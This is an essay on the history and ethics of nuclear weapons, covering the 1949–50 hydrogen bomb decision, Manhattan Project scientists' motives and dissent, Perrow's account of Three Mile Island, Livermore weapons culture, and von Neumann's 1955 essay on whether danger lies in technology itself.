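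The President had ordered a weapon that nobody knew how to make. That February, the Harvard geologist Mather (1950) observed that few scientists were leaving their jobs for the project and that universities weren't taking it on. During 1950, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and Fermi calculated that a fusion reaction in Teller's design would probably die out. Dean told Congress in November that building a single hydrogen bomb might mean giving up as many as 150 ordinary atomic bombs. In March 1951, Teller and Ulam proposed using the X-rays from a fission bomb to compress the fuel before it burned, which removed most of the technical obstacles.

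The United States tested a device of this type at Enewetak, an atoll in the Pacific, on 1 November 1952, with a yield of roughly ten million tons of TNT. By then Teller had quarrelled with Los Alamos and left the project. Invention & Technology's *We Knew That If We Succeeded, We Could At One Blow Destroy a City* recounts that he watched for the shock on a seismograph in a Berkeley basement and telegraphed "It's a boy" to his former colleagues.

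### The scientists who changed sides

The table follows four of the leading scientists through these years, using the evidence that Galison and Bernstein collected.

| | 1944 | Late 1945 | 1947 to mid-1949 | After the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oppenheimer** | For: urged vigorous work on it after the war | Against | Uneasy support, at low priority | Against in October 1949; welcomed the new design in 1951 |
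| **Fermi** | For peacetime development | Against | For: pressed the Commission to take the next steps | Against, if the Soviet Union would give a pledge; worked on it from 1950 |
| **Conant** | Uneasy: hoped the prospect would encourage international control | No stated position in their account | Reluctant support; objected to an intermediate weapon in 1948 | Against, and the strongest voice on the committee |
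| **Teller** | For | For: thought it possible within five years | For, though with little hope of a large programme | For, as fast as possible |

Many others changed their positions too. Lawrence belonged to the panel that opposed the Super in 1945, but he campaigned for it in 1949. Compton, who had preferred defeat in war to using the Super, wanted a faster programme by 1947 or 1948. Bethe took out a patent on such a device in 1949, before the debate began, but later refused to work on the bomb. In February 1950 he told Los Alamos that developing it was "morally wrong and unwise". He agreed to act as a consultant after war broke out in Korea, and joined the work once the Teller–Ulam design had made a Soviet bomb look likely as well.

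The timing of these changes is hard to explain by fixed temperaments. The scientists turned against the Super after Hiroshima and drifted back towards it when the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy at the end of 1946. They split over it after the Soviet test, and mostly came to support it during the Korean War and after the breakthrough of 1951. Their views shifted as their expectations about the Soviet Union and their estimates of whether the bomb would work changed.

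Some people changed their minds even faster. On 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Nine days later he signed an annex saying that nobody should ever make it. He later attributed the change largely to Conant, and told an interviewer that going along with him had been a mistake. Lilienthal's diary records that on the Saturday of the October meeting, Fermi thought one must explore the Super and Rabi was completely opposed to Conant. On the Sunday both men signed the statement calling it an evil thing. The committee might have written a different report if different people had attended or the meeting had lasted another day, which is evidence for a decision explanation of its advice.

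In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* of 25 November 1949, Strauss used the advisers' record against them, noting that a panel that included some of them had in June 1945 called fusion one of the most important subjects for study. The point is fair, because the committee never explained why it had accepted slow work on the Super for more than two years and then wanted to renounce the weapon. But a change of mind does not show that the later opinion is wrong. The advisers had seen what one atomic bomb did to a city, and in 1949 officials were asking them for the first time to approve an all-out programme.

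Character still partly explains these decisions. All of these people heard the same news of the Soviet test, yet Lawrence moved towards the Super and Conant moved away from it. Teller is the clearest case, because he kept urging the bomb when hardly anybody else was interested. Fermi remarked in 1947 that the work needed a theorist of Teller's ability who was much more pessimistic about its chances. But even Teller's effort varied with circumstances. In August 1949, a month before he began demanding an all-out programme, he put the Super last on his list of topics for a weapons meeting.

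Bethe and Teller quarrelled over how much Teller's persistence had mattered. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the successful design had come from a series of accidents, and that the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly any other scientist to give up. Teller maintained that the design grew naturally out of earlier work. In 1955, according to Time's *The Work of Many Men*, he claimed credit only for having continued to believe that the bomb was possible and necessary. Both accounts served a purpose, because Oppenheimer could have delayed the idea by withholding support only if it was a natural next step rather than a stroke of inspiration. Soviet physicists arrived at much the same design by 1954, which favours Teller's version, although by then they knew from the American tests that very large hydrogen bombs worked.

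### Whether the decision could have gone the other way

Truman's decision appears to meet every condition for a decision explanation. He had the authority, he had several written alternatives, and most of the scientists appointed to advise him wanted him to choose one. Galison and Bernstein nevertheless call his choice "virtually inevitable", given his own inclinations, his worry about Congress and public opinion, and his respect for Acheson's judgement. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, recalled that Truman asked only whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when his advisers said yes, told them there was no choice.

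By the end of January the opposition inside the government had shrunk to Lilienthal and the eight advisers, since Smyth and Pike were wavering. Oppenheimer had more or less given up in the autumn, after Acheson asked how anyone could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Robert Bacher, a former commissioner, suggested that open discussion might have changed the outcome. The polls only partly support him. Around the time of the announcement, 73 percent of Americans approved of trying to make the bomb and 18 percent disapproved. About half would have tried for an agreement with the Soviet Union first, and by March 68 percent would have, although most people expected the attempt to fail.

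"Inevitable" could mean only that Truman and Acheson, being who they were, would never have refused, or it could mean that any president would have done the same. Dwight Eisenhower's experience is some evidence for the second, stronger claim. In the spring of 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. Eisenhower was dismayed by the prospect of "nothing but more and more bombs" and considered halting tests. The Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs and Strauss opposed a halt, and he gave way. But by then the bomb existed, so he was under more pressure than Truman had been.

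Herbert York, the first director of Livermore, the weapons laboratory founded at Teller's urging, thought Truman could safely have refused. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and a book the following year, he imagined that the United States had taken the committee's advice. As a worst plausible case, he supposed the Soviet Union had gone ahead just as it did. In August 1953 it tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, with a yield of about 400,000 tons of TNT. York assumed this test would have set off an American crash programme. By then American scientists would have had several more years of theory, experience with fission bombs boosted by a little fusion fuel, and much better computers. He thought they could have had a bomb with a yield of several million tons as early as September 1955, two months before the Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb.

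In the meantime the United States would have had a large stock of atomic bombs. Two weeks after the test of November 1952, the United States exploded a bomb powered by fission alone, with forty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. On York's account, then, restraint might have succeeded, and it would have done the United States little harm if it had failed.

His timetable depends on somebody finding the workable design as quickly after a late start as Teller and Ulam did after an early one. If Bethe was right that the idea was an accident, the United States could have been stuck for years while the Soviet Union moved ahead. The timetable is more plausible if Teller was right that the idea came naturally. This is awkward for the bomb's critics, many of whom sided with Bethe, and equally awkward for Teller, because his view implies that the country could have waited safely.

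Documents that became available after the Cold War help in judging whether restraint might have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb altogether. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (1996), by the Russian weapons physicist German Goncharov, describes them. Soviet scientists had studied fusion weapons since the mid-1940s. In March 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs, who had attended the Los Alamos conference on the Super two years earlier, passed on material about the American designs. In June the Soviet government ordered its physicists to investigate. Andrei Sakharov joined the work that summer and soon proposed the layered design tested in 1953. The formal order to build a hydrogen bomb came on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement.

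The sequence can support either side. The Soviet Union was at work well before Truman spoke, so his refusal would not have kept the idea from Soviet scientists. But both Soviet orders followed news of American activity, as one would expect if each government was reacting to the other. Sakharov, who later became a dissident and had no reason to flatter Stalin, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded the Soviet leaders, who would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. His testimony weighs heavily against the majority's hope of leading by example, but it is weaker evidence about an agreement that both sides could monitor. Both American camps misjudged the timing. The advisers doubted that a Soviet bomb would come within ten years, but it took six. Lawrence and Alvarez wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead.

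A later opportunity came in 1952, when a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief scientist during the war, proposed postponing the first hydrogen test and seeking a ban on such tests. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could develop the bomb without testing. The proposal found no support in Washington, and the test went ahead four months before Stalin died. Truman had wanted to delay it a few days to keep it out of the presidential election, but even that failed because the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers thought a delay too wasteful.

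Poor decisions therefore explain some outcomes better than others. It is hard to see how any American decision alone could have kept the world free of hydrogen bombs after 1949. The United States could more easily have avoided starting a crash programme in secret without first approaching Moscow. Even Strauss and Dean, the two commissioners who favoured the bomb, had recommended in November that the United States approach Moscow first and build the bomb if the talks failed. If the decision contained a clear error, the failure to try this is the best candidate.

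### Operator error

Truman had the authority to refuse, but accident inquiries often blame people with far less power. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that investigators who cite "operator error" tend to be blaming the last person to touch a badly built system. In some systems, he wrote, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. Small faults in such systems will eventually combine into a disaster, and whoever is on duty will appear to have caused it.

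Perrow's main example was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve there stuck open and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument suggested that the reactor's cooling system held too much water, which their training had taught them to fear, so they cut back the emergency pumps. Much of the core melted. Cutting back the pumps was plainly an error in hindsight, but Perrow argued that the operators could not see the situation that made it one.

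An earlier incident at another plant supports him. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and different operators also cut back the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. This comparison is the first half of the substitution test, and it suggests that the fault lay mainly in the design and the training.

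The Ohio incident also supports critics' best objection to Perrow's account, that it leaves out negligence. After the incident, an engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing that operators needed new instructions about the pumps, but the company had not sent any by the time of the accident in Pennsylvania. Those who handled the warning had more than a year to act on it, while the operators had only minutes to respond to the accident. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that poor management explains the accident better than complexity does.

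Perrow held owners and governments responsible for choosing to run such systems, and recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons altogether. He stopped short of excusing everyone, which one could do by pointing to the managers' budgets and deadlines, and then to their superiors' competitors. By his argument, more of the blame belongs to the people who had the knowledge, time and authority to change the arrangement. For the hydrogen bomb, that makes Truman and Acheson much more to blame than Ulam, who did calculations for a project they had approved. Ulam still bears some blame, because he could have stayed away, as Bethe did for a while.

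## How a research project carries its members along

Many of the European refugees who worked on the atomic bomb joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and on 8 May 1945 Germany surrendered, but work at Los Alamos sped up. *Oppenheimer: The Tragic Intellect* (2006), by the sociologist Charles Thorpe, reports that Oppenheimer doubted people there had ever worked harder than in the three months between the surrender and Hiroshima.

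Few of these people had joined to destroy Japanese cities. They ended up helping partly because they enjoyed the problem, and partly because secrecy and the division of labour left the larger questions to others. They also had deadlines to meet, and the reason for the work changed while they were busy with it.

### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British group under the physicist James Chadwick. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) explained why he had joined and why he left. He had persuaded himself that the Allies could stop Hitler from using a bomb only if they could threaten to retaliate. He never expected the Allies to use their own bomb, even against Germany.

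In March 1944 Rotblat heard General Groves say over dinner at the Chadwicks' that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was sure of the meaning, though not of the exact words. Groves gave the story some support in 1954, when he testified that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy. The remark shocked Rotblat because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, but he stayed for another nine months. He already suspected that the Germans could not be close to a bomb if the Americans were taking so long. He explains in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* that he kept working because the Germans might still find a shortcut. He asked to leave when he learned that they had given up.

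The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The file included conversations that agents had invented, which Rotblat could easily disprove. He had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but the meeting was about a private matter and he had Chadwick's permission. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still made Rotblat promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve and spent the rest of his academic career on the medical uses of physics.

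Rotblat pieced together his colleagues' reasons for staying from conversations before and after he left the project. The reason they gave most often was curiosity. They badly wanted to see whether their calculations were correct, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. His list of reasons is more reliable than his estimate of the majority, since he had not been free to discuss his departure with his colleagues.

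### The pleasure of a soluble problem

Oppenheimer made his remark about doing whatever is "technically sweet" on 13 April 1954 in answer to questions about the hydrogen bomb, though people often quote it as a confession about the atomic bomb. He was explaining why he had welcomed the Teller–Ulam design in 1951 after opposing a crash programme in 1949. He added that people argue about what to do with such a thing only after they have had their technical success, and that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. Three days later, according to the headings in Polenberg's edition, he called the new programme "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue about it.

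Oppenheimer was defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, so it helped him to present his objections as partly technical. By 1951 the design had changed, but Truman had also ordered the bomb and the country was at war in Korea. His testimony is good evidence that an elegant design can lead someone to drop an objection, though it gives little reason to think the design was the only cause here.

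During the war, the pleasure of working on a hard problem sometimes competed with the need to finish the weapon. Captain William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of ordnance at Los Alamos, warned Groves against putting an "exciting, elegant research solution" ahead of a finished bomb. Parsons distrusted the explosive lenses, which were blocks of fast and slow explosive designed to focus a blast inwards and squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly. Oppenheimer chose the lenses, and the Nagasaki bomb used them. But he also assured Groves that only a few of his staff were so purely scientific that they would abandon a problem once it looked soluble.

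By May 1945 the chemist George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives work, reported that his division's activities had "lost all semblance to research" and consisted mostly of production, inspection and testing. A soldier in charge of casting the lenses lived at the site for the last three or four weeks before the test and slept on his desk. Curiosity can't account for much of this routine labour, though it may explain why physicists wanted to see the bomb explode.

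On 2 November 1945, shortly after resigning as director, Oppenheimer gave the scientists at Los Alamos his account of their motives. In the speech, which the laboratory has printed as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), he listed fear of a German bomb, curiosity and a sense of adventure. He added the political arguments that the world should know what was possible, and that the United States was the likeliest place for atomic weapons to lead to a reasonable solution. He said he had probably used all these arguments himself at some point, but the real reason was that the work was "an organic necessity". Scientists could not stop such a thing, he said, because they believed that it was good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power over it.

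Rotblat was a scientist and had stopped, so the necessity can't have been strict. Earlier in the same speech, Oppenheimer said the bomb had involved no revolutionary ideas, and he doubted that anyone had learned very much from it in a deep sense. If he was right, love of knowledge explains the discovery of fission much better than it explains more than two years of weapons engineering.

### Division of labour and secrecy

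Groves wanted each person on the Manhattan Project to know only what the job required. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer secured an exception, a regular colloquium where the scientists could discuss the whole project. They knew they were building a bomb, so ignorance of its purpose does not explain why they carried on. They knew much less about the war. Oppenheimer sat on a panel of four scientists that advised the government on using the bomb, and he later said that they "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". Officials had told them that an invasion was inevitable.

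Secrecy also kept people with doubts from finding each other. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, describes how younger scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on reactors and plutonium, organised discussions about the consequences of atomic energy. The Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, and they did not know that their seniors James Franck and Leo Szilard were exploring the same questions. Similarly, anyone at Los Alamos who shared Rotblat's opinion could not have known that a colleague had acted on it.

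In late 1944 or early 1945 Robert Wilson, a young physicist from a Quaker family, called a meeting at Los Alamos on the bomb's impact on civilisation. Oppenheimer warned him that it would cause trouble with the security officers, then came and dominated the discussion. He argued that the scientists should work even harder, so that the founders of the United Nations would know the bomb was real. Wilson recalled that nobody suggested the work might be wrong or proposed leaving. They trusted Oppenheimer to do the right thing. In *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, Thorpe and Shapin argue that lines of authority at the laboratory were unclear and contested, and that people accepted its organisation as legitimate largely because Oppenheimer vouched for it.

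The staff left the question of using the bomb to Oppenheimer. In June 1945 his panel told the government that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems of atomic power. The panel nevertheless recommended using the bomb in the war instead of staging a technical demonstration (text in Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*).

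### Deadlines and sunk effort

David Hawkins, the laboratory's wartime historian, wrote that the project built up an "institutional momentum" that limited many later decisions or even settled them in advance. Thorpe traces much of this momentum to the schedule. Until the middle of 1944, nobody could say when the factories would deliver enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb. The first large shipment of uranium arrived from Oak Ridge in August, and a plutonium reactor at Hanford was ready in September. From then on, every month the laboratory fell behind the factories would count as a month lost in the war.

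A visiting colonel complained that the staff lacked urgency, and on 2 October the laboratory introduced a siren that sounded eight times a day. In March 1945 Oppenheimer set up a "Cowpuncher Committee" to "ride herd on" the plutonium bomb. It met weekly to assign work and adjust the schedule. The laboratory also moved people who worked at the wrong pace. Seth Neddermeyer, who had developed the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives, treated it as ordinary research for a small group. In mid-1944 Oppenheimer put Kistiakowsky in charge of the work and made Neddermeyer an adviser.

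Thorpe argues that this pace left people no room for moral questions. Wilson remembered Roosevelt's death, the German surrender and the preparations for the test following one another too quickly for anyone to react. The physicist Bernard Feld recalled working at least fifteen hours a day and having a "kind of tunnel vision". According to Ed Hammel, a metallurgist, Oppenheimer banned political discussion partly because it used up programme time.

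By 1945 the scientists at the Chicago laboratory had finished designing reactors, and the chemical company DuPont had taken over plutonium production, so they had more time. It was there that organised opposition grew. Since the two laboratories recruited from much the same scientific community, the comparison is about as close as the bomb project comes to the second half of the substitution test. But Thorpe points out other differences. Chicago had Szilard and Franck, it was in a city with looser restrictions, and its scientists already distrusted the project's leaders after quarrelling with DuPont.

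The claim that people at Los Alamos had no time to think also calls for caution. Most of those who made it were looking back on something they regretted. In May 1945, scientists there had time to help choose the target cities and discuss the psychological effect of an attack.

The money already spent put pressure on the people in charge. The project cost about $2 billion during the war, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. In March 1945 Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves had heard of nobody, and replied that flinching would make a complete mess, including of the reputations of everyone who had authorised, urged or even permitted the work. Groves recorded the conversation at the time, which makes it unusually direct evidence of this pressure. Past effort seems to have affected the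 scientists more by making them want to see the work finished.

### A purpose that changes during the work

Victor Weisskopf, a physicist from Vienna, had joined the Manhattan Project out of fear of a German bomb and secretly hoped that the difficulties would be insurmountable. He said that the staff's attitude changed "imperceptibly" until achieving their goal became the overriding aim. Richard Feynman said that he "simply didn't think" when Germany was defeated, and it did not occur to him to reconsider. He blamed himself for forgetting why he had started.

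Other people found new reasons, such as shortening the war with Japan or showing the world that it could not survive another war. In July 1945 Teller wrote to Szilard that using the bomb in combat "might even be the best thing", because it would help to convince everybody of this. Teller's argument required somebody to use a bomb that Rotblat had originally justified making so that nobody would use it.

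For the officials in charge, the purpose had changed much less. Byers cites minutes of May 1943 in which the project's Military Policy Committee favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target. It thought the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Groves and Patterson agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. So some of what the scientists experienced as drift came from plans that others had made without telling them. Regular reviews of the scientists' reasons might have helped Feynman, but they would not have revealed the committee's plans.

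Galison and Bernstein found that virtually no scientist challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat, but by 1949 many saw ethical questions in even the possibility of a hydrogen bomb. This fits the idea that people object more readily before an all-out programme begins, although by 1949 the scientists had also seen what happened to Hiroshima.

### The dissent and its effect

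By early 1945 small groups in Chicago were questioning the use of a weapon that they "were trying so hard to build", in the words of the Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*. A committee under Franck, with Szilard among its members, put its objections in writing on 11 June. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would lose the United States public support around the world, start an arms race and make international control harder to achieve. It asked for a demonstration in an uninhabited area first.

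The report came too late to shape the official advice. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War, had already agreed to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a covering memo that Byers thinks he wrote to weaken it. A few days later Oppenheimer's panel, which included Compton, said it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

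Szilard then drafted a petition to Truman, arguing that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified, at least until the United States had published its terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. The Nuclear Museum counts 69 signatures in Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, and says that neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before Hiroshima. Oppenheimer stopped it from circulating at Los Alamos. Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, recalls in his memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that there were meetings there too about the bomb and its political implications.

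In July 1945, at Compton's suggestion, the chemist Farrington Daniels polled the Chicago scientists. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections covered.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way to bring prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
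| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

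Ptak (2008) observes that people have read these figures to suit themselves. Adding the first three rows gives 87 percent who accepted some military use, at least as a last resort. Adding the second, third and fourth gives 83 percent who wanted some kind of demonstration. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest, since it could mean a bomb on an isolated base, or possibly even one bomb on a city followed by a pause.

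Only 15 percent of respondents chose the option that best describes what the government did, so most preferred something else, and their preference did not determine the outcome. The poll doesn't show that they had been carried along against their will in building the bomb, because Daniels never asked whether they should have built it or stopped when Germany surrendered. Nor does it show what scientists at Los Alamos thought. And since the Interim Committee had made its recommendation weeks earlier, the poll doesn't show whether the same opinions would have mattered if scientists had organised in 1944.

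### Momentum and separate choices

A research project continues because people keep choosing to work on it, rather than through momentum. Some scientists left the bomb project, refused to join it or limited their role in it. The physicist Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's first deputy, resigned in the spring of 1943 after about six weeks because he could not accept Groves's security rules. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission, refused to join. Rabi declined to be associate director but served as a consultant. The many soldiers who worked in the laboratory could not resign, but most civilian scientists had other work to return to.

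Thorpe accepts much of this objection. He writes that Groves, Parsons and the scientists made the project seem unstoppable, and he identifies some of their choices. Groves gave the Air Force dates earlier than he expected to meet, so that it would be ready to use the bomb without delay. Parsons spent months making sure that a successful test would lead directly to an attack. The men who created this momentum deserve more of the responsibility than a technician who kept to the dates they set.

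Thorpe goes further and argues that, because only Rotblat left on moral grounds, the project's social organisation rather than their reasons must explain why the others kept working. But many who stayed believed that the bomb would end a war in which people were dying every day. Someone who considered leaving and stayed for that reason was not carried along, even if mistaken. Thorpe's explanation works better for Feynman and Wilson, who said that leaving had not occurred to them. Even for them it is no excuse, and Feynman called his own failure to reconsider immoral.

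### Weapons scientists at Livermore

Wartime pressure lasted only a few years, but Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, designed nuclear weapons for decades. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons, began fieldwork there in 1987 and published the results as *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He had no access to secret work, so he lived in the town, interviewed scientists and joined in their social life. He found that the scientists included political liberals and committed Christians. They had thought about the ethics of their work, and most believed they were designing weapons to prevent a war. Some said they would have been less comfortable designing conventional weapons, because armies actually use those.

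Gusterson argued that people largely learned this view after they arrived. Many had taken the job for its interesting physics, good equipment and freedom from academic competition. The security investigation and the secrecy then set them apart from outsiders, and they absorbed their colleagues' way of talking about the weapons. He compared nuclear tests to rites of initiation. A scientist who brought a design through a successful test gained standing in the laboratory and confidence that people could control such weapons.

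This suggests that a laboratory can shape its members' consciences without keeping them too busy to think. But people who objected strongly to nuclear weapons seldom applied to Livermore, so it is hard to tell which of its recruits' views came from the laboratory. Even if they learned to believe in deterrence there, the belief could still be true. Gusterson noted that anti-nuclear activists also learned their fears in groups, and Rotblat recognised the argument for deterrence as the one that had first persuaded him to work on the bomb.

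Both American laboratories outlasted the Soviet Union, as Los Alamos had outlasted the German threat. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002), a study based on fieldwork at Los Alamos, describes how the arms race and the cycle of designing and testing new weapons organised working life there throughout the Cold War. After the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, the laboratories took on the job of maintaining confidence in the existing weapons without exploding them, which gave many of the same people new and difficult technical problems.

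## Whether the danger lies in the technology itself

A laboratory's deadlines and loyalties can explain why its members kept building weapons, but not why those weapons threaten the whole world. Von Neumann looked for that explanation in technology itself. The business magazine Fortune published his essay in June 1955, and its editors introduced him as a constructive pessimist. He looked ahead to 1980 and blamed no single invention. He thought better aircraft and communications might have made every country indefensible even without nuclear weapons.

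### Von Neumann's premises

Von Neumann described the industrial revolution as consisting of cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication. He argued that people mostly used faster machines to carry out larger tasks in the same time, rather than the same tasks in less time, because reaction times and habits set the pace of human affairs. Speed therefore enlarged the area that a business, an army or a government could affect.

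Everyday travel fits this premise well. The physicist Cesare Marchetti argued in 1994 that people have long spent about an hour a day travelling, so faster transport has led to larger cities rather than more free time. The premise fits war less well, because a bomber in 1955 needed many hours to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, while a missile needs about thirty minutes, which leaves much less time to decide how to respond. Von Neumann feared that a minor invention could decide a nuclear war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. It would be more accurate to say only that machines became faster and people did not, so people act over larger areas, have less time to think, or both.

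Von Neumann then pointed out that the earth is finite. From the middle of the eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industrial countries could spread over more territory and combine into larger political units. He called this a safety factor that had absorbed the tensions of technical progress, and thought it was running out. But the expansion was not especially safe. European states relieved their tensions partly by conquering other peoples, and they also fought one another over colonies.

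Meanwhile, the range of weapons had outgrown the size of states. Von Neumann judged that by 1940 only Russia could suffer a major defeat without collapsing, and that soon every nation would be as unstable in war as Manhattan Island would have been against the weapons of 1900. He was right about defence, since no country can reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack. But a country that can't defend itself may still deter an attack if it can retaliate. From 1960 the United States kept missiles on submarines that a surprise attack was unlikely to destroy, and the Soviet Union later did the same. Von Neumann saw little chance of a "purely passive equilibrium" between them, yet neither has fired a nuclear weapon at the other. Historians still disagree about how much of this was due to luck.

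Von Neumann's next premise was that nobody can separate useful techniques from harmful ones, or "the lions from the lambs". He cited military secrecy as evidence. Officials had worked hard to keep secret science apart from open science, and their success lasted perhaps five years. A ban on a harmful technique would have to last much longer, and it would have to hold everywhere, because any country that broke it would gain a military advantage. He thought an authority strong enough to enforce such a ban could exist only once the world had already settled its international problems.

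He concluded from all this that the more useful a technique could be, the more it could also destabilise the world. Scientists who knew how to improve one region's climate, for example, would also know how to ruin another's. He was careful to write "can", and usefulness and danger do not always go together. Smallpox vaccination was extremely useful and threatened nobody, although countries stopped vaccinating after the disease disappeared, which left new generations with no protection against the virus as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said that the Soviet Union went on producing the virus. Nuclear warheads, by contrast, are among the most dangerous things people have made and have almost no use except as weapons. Usefulness is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous any one technique is, even if the growth of technical power as a whole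 increases the damage people can do.

### Neutral in purpose but not in effect

In the same essay, von Neumann called technology "neutral all through" and its danger "intrinsic". These statements are compatible because the first is about the purposes technology can serve and the second is about its effects. A technique is neutral in purpose if people can use it for any aim, and neutral in effect if adding it to the world leaves the overall danger about the same. A faster car's speed is neutral in purpose because it serves a doctor and a bank robber equally well, but it is not neutral in effect, because a crash at twice the speed releases four times the energy, whoever is driving.

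"Intrinsic" is still too strong a word for what he had argued. He attributed the crisis to technology's relation to geography and political organisation, so the same techniques would be less dangerous on a larger planet or in a world whose states had stopped fighting. His explanation is therefore structural, with the technology and the division of the world into rival states both forming part of the situation.

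### The forecasts for 1980

Von Neumann hedged most of his forecasts and expected some of the changes only "a few decades hence", so what had happened by 1980 is a rough test of them.

| What von Neumann expected | The position in 1980 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors would compete with coal and oil, and energy might eventually be free | Reactors supplied about 8 percent of the world's electricity, and oil cost more than ten times as much as in early 1973 |
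| Industry would transform chemical elements on a large scale | Hardly anyone did, apart from producers of plutonium and of isotopes for medicine and research |
| Computers would control industrial processes and help with planning | They did, and microprocessors had been on sale since 1971 |
| People would intervene in the climate on a scale difficult to imagine | Nobody had, though the United States seeded clouds over Indochina from 1967 to 1972 to wash out supply routes |
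| More nations would acquire powerful offensive weapons | Britain, France and China had hydrogen bombs, and India had tested a nuclear device |
| The crisis would go far beyond all earlier patterns | The world had more than 50,000 nuclear warheads, up from a few thousand, but nobody had used one in war since 1945 |

His predictions were best on computing, which he knew firsthand, and worst on energy. On climate, he identified the right mechanism, noting that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, but he expected the danger to come from deliberate climate control. The warming that followed illustrates his thesis better than the climatic warfare he imagined, because it came from ordinary, useful engines and power stations whose owners meant no harm.

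### Techniques that governments have held back

Von Neumann wrote that "the counsel of restraint is unlikely to be heeded", and he thought people would exploit climate control as soon as they had it. American cloud seeding over Indochina supports his view. But in 1977 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a treaty against hostile changes to the environment that are widespread, long-lasting or severe.

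Biological weapons are a harder test, because several armies had developed them. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It banned germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, without trying to divide microbiology into useful and harmful subjects. Von Neumann was therefore right that nobody could separate the useful techniques from the harmful ones, but a ban did not have to separate them, as he had inferred it would.

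He was also right that a ban would tempt states to cheat. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. The convention still has no inspectors. American restraint may also have been easy, since the United States had nuclear weapons and its leaders doubted that biological weapons would be very useful.

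Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people feared. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, and more than sixty years later nine do. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped, as did American and Soviet pressure on allies, who received protection in return. These measures did not require a world government. But civilian and military techniques proved as closely related as von Neumann had said, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Slow proliferation also has not eliminated the existing arsenals.

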